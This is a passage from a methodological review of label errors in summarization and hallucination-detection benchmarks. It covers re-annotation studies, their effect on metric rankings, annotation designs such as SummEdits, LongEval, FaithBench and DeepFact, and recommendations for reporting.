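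Seo and colleagues warn against applying their figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the full datasets. Their filter had removed vague statements, so the original data probably contain more ambiguity. In one test, the filter kept 15 of 100 claims from RAGTruth and 94 of 100 from REVEAL. Their sample also has equal class sizes, which gives extra weight to whichever label is rare in the original dataset. Nobody checked the remaining claims, so the rate in the sample itself could be higher than 16%.

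### A blind review of four datasets

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE: XSumFaith, BEGIN (dialogue replies), VitaminC (claims about Wikipedia passages) and PAWS (paraphrases). GPT-4 and PaLM2 judged each example with four prompts, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities into one verdict. Where that verdict contradicted the label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing the label or the verdict, then discussed their disagreements.

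The counts below follow from the published percentages. The last column is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Labelled consistent | Disputed by the models | Labels found wrong | Error rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSumFaith | 17 | 63 | 27 | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | 62 | 55 | 34 | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | 84 | 28 | 13 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
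| PAWS | 71 | 36 | 10 | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The reviewers sided with the models on 84 of 182 disputed labels (46%), so automatically relabelling every disputed example would have introduced more errors than it removed. When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right in over two thirds of the disputes.

The XSumFaith sample has more wrong labels than "consistent" labels, so even if all 17 "consistent" labels were wrong, at least ten "inconsistent" ones must have been wrong too. After correction, the consistent class could have anywhere from 10 to 44 summaries. A metric's true positive rate on the recorded labels is calculated from only those 17 summaries, so it is very weak evidence of how the metric scores summaries that are really consistent.

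Some of these errors may come from the labelling rule, since Maynez and colleagues' own rule would make about twice as many summaries consistent.

### Metrics that had learned the labels' mistakes

Nahum and colleagues ranked nine metrics by ROC-AUC before and after the corrections. Seven are prompted language models, and the other two are versions of DeBERTa, a much smaller model, that the researchers had trained on other examples from the same four datasets. One of these two, the "NLI model", had also been trained on general entailment data. The "expected" column, calculated by applying the noise formula to the corrected scores, shows what each metric would have scored on the recorded labels if its mistakes were unrelated to the label errors.

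| Metric | Recorded labels | Expected | Corrected labels | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1, 2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 2, 8 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3, 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 4, 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 5, 5 |
| PaLM2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 6, 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 7, 6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 8, 7 |
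| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 9, 9 |

The rank correlation is 0.57, much lower than the 0.90 for ClearFacts. Scores rose by up to 15% in relative terms, or 12 points for GPT-4, but both trained metrics did worse.

On the recorded labels, all seven language models scored within about 0.01 of the expected value, while the two trained metrics scored 0.12 to 0.13 above it. The trained metrics had learned from labels with the same faults as the test labels, so repeating those faults raised their scores. DeBERTa-v3's published accuracy implies that it agreed with the recorded label on roughly 50 of the 84 examples where that label was wrong.

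Nahum and colleagues similarly suggest that DeBERTa-v3 learned too low a rate of consistent texts from the faulty training labels. After correction, 58% of the examples with changed labels are consistent, but the metric accepted only 36% of these examples. It accepted almost the same share of the other examples, 36% of which were labeled consistent.

GPT-4 and PaLM2 have an unfair advantage in this ranking because they were used to choose which labels to review, so their combined verdict is necessarily correct on all 84 changed labels. Without them, the NLI model stays first, and DeBERTa-v3 is the only metric that moves relative to the others, falling from second of seven to sixth. The evidence against DeBERTa-v3 is therefore fairly strong, but GPT-4's lead over the NLI model may result from how the labels were selected for review.

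This explanation fits MiniCheck less well. Its training data did not include the annotations in ClearFacts, so it could not have learned their particular mistakes.

### Two newer models review QAGS and SummEval

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to recheck the 235 CNN and Daily Mail summaries in QAGS and the 1,600 summaries in SummEval. The two models and the label did not all agree on 41 summaries from QAGS and 242 from SummEval. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 from QAGS and the first 100 from SummEval.

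The two reviewers could see the original label, both models' reasons and the passages they had marked. If the reviewers still disagreed after a discussion, the majority of five votes decided the label. Each reviewer and each model had one vote, and the original label counted as the fifth. So when both models opposed the original label, one reviewer agreeing with them was enough to change it.

After the labels were corrected, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS rose from 86.0 to 90.2 and Gemini's from 87.7 to 96.2. On SummEval, the estimated increases were from 88.7 to 91.0 for GPT-5 Mini and from 86.9 to 90.7 for Gemini. Gemini scored higher on QAGS and GPT-5 Mini scored higher on SummEval, both before and after correction. Atasoy and colleagues tested no other metrics, so their result mainly confirms that models score higher when people review the models' objections to the labels.

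When both models found an error in a summary labelled consistent, the reviewers agreed in 43 of 44 cases, but when both accepted a summary labelled inconsistent, the reviewers agreed in only 27 of 40. The models may have been more accurate when they found errors. The reviewers may also have found specific objections persuasive, because a marked passage is easier to confirm than the absence of any error. They also tended to choose "inconsistent" when in doubt.

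### Why the corrections went in different directions

The GPT-4 check of AggreFact found only errors that annotators had missed, because Laban and colleagues reviewed only summaries labelled consistent. The later projects reviewed examples with either label and found mistakes in both groups. Most of the counts below are calculated from published shares, and the ClearFacts counts use the split of GrayFacts' labels given earlier.

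| Review | "Inconsistent" labels found wrong | "Consistent" labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, Laban and colleagues | Not reviewed | 80 |
| Four TRUE datasets, Nahum and colleagues | 49 of 406 (12%) | 35 of 234 (15%) |
| ClearFacts, Seo and colleagues | 79 of 873 (9%) | 38 of 876 (4%) |
| QAGS, Atasoy and colleagues | 6 of 122 (5%) | 16 of 113 (14%) |
| SummEval, first 100 conflicts, Atasoy and colleagues | 22 | 56 |

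Class sizes explain part of the pattern. In the four TRUE datasets, most corrections changed "inconsistent" to "consistent", but only because the sample had more "inconsistent" labels. The error rate was slightly higher among "consistent" labels.

A one-directional check can miss many label errors, as AggreFact's CNN and Daily Mail summaries show. ClearFacts started with 47 of these summaries labelled inconsistent and ended with 21. Only 12 summaries from this dataset were ambiguous, so at least 14 of the 47 labels (30%) must have changed to "consistent".

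An error rate of 30% among the "inconsistent" labels would matter a great deal for LLM-AggreFact, which has very few inconsistent summaries of this kind. Even if all the "consistent" labels were right, a perfect metric would have a balanced accuracy of about 85 on summaries of this kind. The true rate may be lower, since the estimate comes from 47 summaries and from reviewers who had read a model's argument.

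The prompts also affected which labels the models disputed. The ClearFacts prompt included an instruction to accept a claim if the document strongly implied it, which leads a model to dispute "inconsistent" labels on claims that the document supports only indirectly. Atasoy and colleagues instead asked for any information that the article did not support, which leads a model to dispute "consistent" labels.

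This effect can be large. In one of Seo and colleagues' experiments, o3-mini accepted 131 of the 159 claims in GrayFacts with the lenient prompt, but 82 with a stricter prompt and nine worked examples. If they had used the stricter version to select claims for review, they would probably have reviewed a different set, with fewer disputed "inconsistent" labels.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human judgements of 900 answers and found a similar effect in question answering. Prompts that required support from a short reference answer led judge models to reject many true answers that only added detail. Prompts that asked about factual correctness reduced this bias for most combinations of judge and answering model. The human labels record whether an answer is true, not whether it agrees with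 a source, so only the finding about the prompt's influence applies to summarization.

The unit of annotation may also matter. Most claims in ClearFacts are single sentences, while SummEval's annotators rated whole summaries. Zhang and colleagues point out that if people who judge whole summaries overlook isolated errors, a metric can rank first by overlooking them too. They use a correlation test to detect this leniency. In their simulation of AggreFact's CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the test gave a difference of only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from lenient annotators, so a small difference does not show that a dataset is free of the problem. They did not re-rank metrics with corrected labels, so the effect on actual leaderboards is unknown.

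### Rankings of summarizers

Researchers also use human labels to test whether a metric ranks summarizers correctly. When Godbole and Jia tested such rankings, they counted every disagreement with the labels as the metric's error. They acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate or ambiguous and leave that problem to later work.

Correcting the labels could remove some of these errors. On TofuEval's interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo flagged fewer unsupported claims than the annotators did. ClearFacts includes 50 claims from the same dataset that the annotators had labelled inconsistent, and only 31 inconsistent claims remained after its review. GPT-4-turbo may therefore have underestimated the error rate by less than the original labels suggest. But the ClearFacts review started from objections generated by similar models, including GPT-4o, so it cannot confirm this.

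Errors that annotators miss could reverse the ranking of two summarizers. Suppose an older summarizer makes crude errors in 15% of its summaries, and annotators miss a tenth of them. A newer one makes subtle errors in 18%, and annotators miss 40% of those. The recorded error rates would be 13.5% and 10.8%, so the newer summarizer would wrongly rank higher, and a metric that ranked the two correctly would be marked wrong.

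Wrong labels also limit attempts to adjust the metrics. Godbole and Jia tuned a metric's threshold on RAGTruth so that its estimate of one system's error rate matched the human rate, and applied it to the other systems. On responses about businesses from Yelp, this reduced the average misestimate from 15.4 points to 6.0, while tuning for balanced accuracy instead raised it to 19.3. The later re-annotations of RAGTruth found many errors that the original annotators had missed, so a threshold that reproduces the original rate will make a metric undercount errors by about as much as those annotators did.

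## Ways to obtain more reliable labels

Reviewing an old dataset usually leaves most of its labels unchecked. Researchers who build a new dataset can make the annotators' task easier, or plan for labels that turn out to be debatable or wrong.

### Small edits to a checked summary

Laban and colleagues designed SummEdits so that annotators mostly compare two versions of a summary instead of searching a whole document for errors. An annotator first reads a document and a "seed" summary, and discards the pair if the summary is inconsistent or badly written. A language model then writes about 30 new versions of the seed, each with a small edit. The same annotator labels every version consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and the benchmark excludes the borderline ones.

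If the seed is "The council voted to close the pool, which needed £400,000 of repairs", changing "close" to "shut" keeps the sentence consistent, while changing the sum to £40,000 makes it inconsistent. Changing "needed" to "urgently needed" would be borderline. Annotators know where any new error must be, so they should miss far fewer errors. The method also avoids very small classes, as 37% of the 6,348 versions are consistent.

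SummEdits covers ten kinds of text, from news to Shakespeare's plays. At least a fifth of the edited summaries in each had more than one annotator. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.82 with all three labels, and 0.92 on the easier summaries left after removing those that any annotator had labeled borderline.

Laban and colleagues' annotation cost $3,000 and took about 150 hours, or roughly 85 seconds per label, compared with an estimated 30 minutes per example for FRANK. They calculate that, at the same pay, annotating a new kind of text would cost $300 with their method and $6,000 with FRANK's.

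This twentyfold saving is per label, and the labels are not independent. Most of the ten parts started with 40 documents, and 58% of the seeds passed the first check, which leaves about 23 documents with 27 versions each. A metric that misreads one document may misjudge many of its versions. If its errors on versions of the same document have a correlation of r, n labels in groups of m are worth only n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. With r = 0.1 and m = 27, the divisor is 3.6, and the saving shrinks to about sixfold. (FRANK also has several summaries per article, so its labels lose some value too.)

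If the annotator overlooks an error in the seed during the first step, the error also carries over to every version labelled consistent, which would typically make about ten labels wrong. Errors were common in the seeds that ChatGPT had written, and annotators rejected 17.8% of them as inconsistent.

A more basic question is whether edited errors resemble natural ones. Laban and colleagues tested several metrics on both kinds. The first column below covers 150 hand-picked examples from FactCC, most with an artificial error such as a swapped name or date. The second covers AggreFact's summaries from the newest systems. All scores are balanced accuracy.

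| Metric | FactCC, artificial errors | AggreFact, natural errors | SummEdits, news | SummEdits, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 67.2 | 76.0 | 61.7 | 55.7 |
| QAFactEval | 93.6 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 65.7 |
| SummaC | 96.8 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 73.6 | 83.3 | 82.4 |

The three older metrics rank in opposite orders on SummEdits, which has artificial errors, and AggreFact, which has natural ones. DAE ranks first on AggreFact but last on SummEdits, even on news, so subject matter alone cannot explain the difference. Some of DAE's lead on AggreFact may come from wrong labels in that dataset. Even so, a ranking on edited errors is a poor guide to the ranking on AggreFact.

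The edits produce some kinds of error more often than others. Among the inconsistent versions, 78% have a changed name or phrase and 48% have a word replaced by its opposite, but only 22% have an invented fact. Small edits are also unlikely to reproduce a misreading of a whole story, like the summary in StorySumm that described a killing as a romance.

ChatGPT wrote all the edits in SummEdits because most other models rewrote the summaries completely. Laban and colleagues warn that this could favour models similar to ChatGPT. ChatGPT did come second to GPT-4, but such a bias would widen its lead over PaLM2 on SummEdits, and that lead was smaller there (2.3 points) than on AggreFact (13.2 points).

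### Judging clauses instead of whole summaries

Long summaries are hard to judge as a whole. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) split summaries of around 200 words at conjunctions and punctuation. Three annotators judged whether the source supported each piece, and the summary's score was the share of supported pieces. The study compared these scores with whole-summary ratings of the same 120 summaries.

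Annotators agreed more closely when they gave finer scores instead of rating each summary as a whole. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of science fiction stories, and from 14.0 to 7.8 on average across three sets. Both methods ranked the summarizers in the same order. The finer scores also made tests of metrics more precise. On biomedical articles, the uncertainty in a metric's correlation with human scores averaged 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the whole-summary ratings.

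Part of this gain comes from averaging, because mistakes on separate pieces partly cancel out. If an annotator has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each piece in a 20-piece summary, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20), or 6.7 points. That is close to the figure for the stories, so a small spread does not prove that the individual judgements are accurate.

Labelling errors no longer cancel out when researchers recombine the pieces into a strict label, because false alarms then add up just as they do with sentence labels. Averaging avoids this problem, but it gives a 20-piece summary with one serious error the same score, 95, as one with a trivial error. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that weighting all pieces equally is a limitation, especially for medical summaries.

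Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide errors in how the claims are connected. In "The council voted to close the pool because Ann Reyes objected," both clauses can be true even if her objection wasn't the reason for the vote. Annotators who judge the clauses separately may accept both and miss the false explanation.

To save work, annotators can judge a random half of the pieces. The resulting ranking of summaries still matched the ranking from full annotation well, with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) of 0.78 to 0.89, although the spread between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. This shortcut suits average scores much better than strict labels. If a summary has one unsupported piece and each of three annotators sees a different random half, there is only a 50% chance that at least two of them will see that piece.

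Highlighting relevant passages in the source did not improve annotators' accuracy or agreement. On 50 altered and 50 unaltered pieces, accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them, and agreement was also slightly lower with them. Annotators found the highlights least useful when the source did not support the piece, which is the case that matters most for finding errors.

### Extra labels for debatable cases

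With only two labels, annotators have to choose one even when careful readers could defend either. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) added two more. A "benign" passage goes beyond the source but agrees with common knowledge, as when a summary supplies President Biden's first name. A passage is "questionable" if people would disagree on how to classify it, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes. Clear errors that are not benign are "unwanted".

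Eleven annotators marked passages in 750 summaries, which ten language models had written from the same 75 texts. After the annotators discussed their disagreements, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for separating consistent from unwanted summaries, 0.68 with benign as a third class, and 0.58 with questionable as the third class and benign counted as consistent. In the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

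The best metric, RAGAS, which uses GPT-4o to check single claims, had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, and many others were close to 50%. These scores are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose texts for which five existing metrics disagreed on many summaries. If five metrics split three to two on a summary, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries is between 40% and 60%, however good they are elsewhere.

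The unit of judgement also affected metric rankings. When Bao and colleagues scored sentences instead of summaries, RAGAS fell from first place to joint last. They had counted as consistent every sentence that RAGAS did not explicitly check, which may account for some of the fall.

For their main ranking, Bao and colleagues treated questionable summaries as inconsistent and benign ones as consistent. They gave each summary the worst label any annotator had chosen (an any-vote rule). Tamber and colleagues instead used the worst label with majority support and left out both grey labels (questionable and benign). They tested FaithJudge, a prompted language model that is given the human annotations of the other nine summaries of the same text. The scores below, calculated from their published counts, show how FaithJudge's score would have changed under other treatments of the grey labels.

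| Treatment of the grey labels | Consistent | Inconsistent | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both left out | 203 | 396 | 84.0 |
| Both inconsistent | 203 | 547 | 79.4 |
| Benign consistent, questionable inconsistent | 287 | 463 | 78.2 |
| Both consistent | 354 | 396 | 76.7 |

FaithJudge gives the same answers in every row, but its score varies by more than seven points. Many neighbouring metrics on a leaderboard differ by less than that, so scores are comparable only if everyone treats the grey labels the same way.

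The treatment of grey labels can also change the ranking of summarizers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 48% error rate and shared third place when only unwanted errors were counted. With both grey labels included, its rate was 83% and it came seventh, because the most serious problem in many of its summaries was a benign addition.

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) consider FaithBench's definitions too vague and give examples that they believe its annotators mislabelled. Their dataset, VeriGray, has 2,044 sentences and two stricter grey categories.

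An "out-dependent" sentence follows from the document only with outside facts, and the annotator has to cite a source for them. In one example, the document says the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters. An "ambiguous" sentence has several readings that need different labels, and the dataset keeps all of them. One summary says a plant moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", which is supported if 2007 is the year of the protests but not if it is the year of the move. About 9% of the sentences are out-dependent and fewer than 1% are ambiguous.

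Ding and colleagues scored 15 metrics in two ways. One was balanced accuracy without the grey sentences. The other included the grey sentences, ordered all the labels from contradicted to explicitly supported, and measured how often a metric put a pair of sentences in the wrong order, counting ties as half an error. The top eight metrics ranked in the same order both ways.

GPT-5 took the first two places, once with access to web pages and once without, but it had two advantages. It was one of five models whose objections determined which labels the annotators rechecked, so it may have benefited from the same selection effect as in ClearFacts. In the run with web pages, it also had access to the same pages that the annotators had saved as evidence.

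### Keeping every vote

Researchers can also publish every annotator's vote instead of a single label. Readers can then apply any labelling rule, or give a metric partial credit equal to the share of annotators who agree with it.

Suppose five annotators agree unanimously on 80 summaries and split three to two on another 20. Metric G matches the majority label on 76 of the unanimous summaries and 10 of the split ones, while metric H matches it on 72 and 16. H leads 88 to 86 when both are scored against majority labels. If each metric instead gets partial credit equal to the share of annotators who agree with it, G leads 86.0 to 83.2, because H's advantage came entirely from the split summaries, where annotators were almost evenly divided.

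However, a few votes give only a rough estimate of readers' opinions. If readers in general are evenly divided on a summary, three annotators will still be unanimous 25% of the time, while ten will be unanimous only 0.2% of the time. Collecting ten votes is expensive, and Dorner and Hardt showed that spending the same budget on more summaries often identifies the better metric more reliably. Ding and colleagues offer their categories as a cheaper alternative to large-scale voting.

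Split votes can also come from carelessness instead of ambiguity, and even a complete record of votes cannot reveal an error that everyone missed.

### Labels that metrics can challenge

In DeepFact, Huang and colleagues had annotators check claims against the scientific literature instead of a single source, which can take hours for one difficult claim. A metric's results can also be used to challenge the labels.

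In one study, PhD students checked claims in reports from their own fields. The claims included 143 hidden test items with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error. Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly. In three further rounds, they reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of increasingly strong AI verifiers and changed a label if they found the verifier's evidence better. Their accuracy rose to 80%, then 86%, and finally 90.9%.

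Most of the claims with known answers were incorrect, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The improvement therefore mainly shows that the students caught more planted errors, and is only weak evidence about how they treated correct claims.

In the first review round, the students adopted a verifier's correct answer on 22.4% of the known claims and a wrong one on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, the student and the verifier had both been wrong, and the students corrected none of these, so this kind of review does not remove mistakes that people and verifiers share.

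The whole benchmark has 944 claims and took more than 400 expert hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. The three review rounds took up about a third of the work on the test claims, since the students reconsidered only disputed labels. Reviewing fewer disputes would save time but leave more errors. In a simulation, final accuracy on the known claims was 76.2% when a random quarter of the disputes were reviewed and 89.5% when three quarters were.

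Huang and colleagues also ran their own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, on older datasets. It contradicted the labels of 36 of 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from language models' answers. The researchers inspected all 36 and judged that 32 probably reflected annotation noise. One label rejected the claim that computing with an abacus does not need large amounts of energy. But the 32 also include debatable claims, such as one that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s.

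The inspectors had built the verifier, and they did not check the 164 claims on which it agreed with the label. If the verifier were scored as correct in all 32 disputes, its accuracy would rise from 82% to 98%. The paper estimates 93% and doesn't explain the difference.

In a more independent check on ExpertQA, experts relabelled 30 disputed claims without seeing the verifier's answer or the original label, and agreed with the verifier on 28. However, these labels record whether a sentence is true, while LLM-AggreFact tests whether a given text supports it. The result therefore does not explain why scores on ExpertQA in LLM-AggreFact have hardly changed.

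Revisable labels may come to favour the metrics that propose the revisions. DeepFact-Eval proposed changes in the last two rounds and then had the highest accuracy on the finished benchmark, at 83.4%, 14 points ahead of the best competing method, GPT-Researcher. GPT-Researcher was not used to challenge the labels, because Huang and colleagues held no further rounds for methods that did worse than DeepFact-Eval on claims with known answers. The results on those claims support DeepFact-Eval's first place, since the answers do not depend on the revisions, but the size of its lead may be inflated.

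To guard against drift, Huang and colleagues plan to monitor accuracy on hidden claims with known answers and to bring experts back once revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels, which is 31 claims on the test set. If all 31 changes wrongly favoured one metric, its accuracy could rise by five points before an expert intervened. Collecting objections from every ranked metric would reduce this bias, and experts could also recheck a random sample of undisputed labels.

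### What a benchmark should report

Readers can judge a ranking only if they know how the labels were produced, and papers often don't report this. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 44 papers with human evaluations of long summaries. Of the 33 that used several annotators per summary, only 12 reported agreement between annotators. Just two of the 44 released the raw annotations.

A benchmark should state its labelling rule in full, including the exact question, the number of votes needed for each label and the treatment of borderline cases. The question matters because similar labels can measure different things. In one test by Valjakka and colleagues, labels based on a short reference answer flagged 52.9% of factually correct answers, but only 23.2% after the researchers removed the extra detail. Those flags are mistakes if the benchmark measures factual correctness, but many of them might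 be correct if it measures whether the reference supports the answer.

Researchers should report class counts with every score, for each dataset and subset, because the smaller class largely determines the margin of error. They should report raw agreement alongside kappa, preferably with separate agreement for each label. They should also state whether the figures date from before or after discussion, and how many items they had removed. These choices changed the coefficients considerably for FaithBench and SummEdits.

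Comparisons of two metrics should report a confidence interval for the difference between their scores on the same items, since separate intervals don't account for how often the metrics make the same mistakes. The interval should also account for items that come from the same document. Huang and colleagues drew 15 reports with replacement 20,000 times and recalculated DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher each time. The 95% interval for the lead was 7.4 to 23.3 points. If the two verifiers disagreed on 30% of the claims, treating the 621 test claims as independent would have given an interval only about half as wide.

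Scores also need a version number if the labels or test items can change. An earlier version of *FaithBench* (2024) gave two MiniCheck models almost identical scores of 55.0. In the published version, one scored 52.0 and the other 55.2.

Finally, researchers should report the ranking under several reasonable labelling rules, such as a majority vote, an any-vote rule, and a version without the debatable items. For metrics that need a threshold, they should report results with both a fixed threshold and one retuned for each rule, so that readers can separate the effect of the labels from the effect of tuning. These comparisons require no new annotation if the researchers have kept the individual votes. If two metrics change places when the rule changes, researchers should report the reversal instead of naming a single winner.
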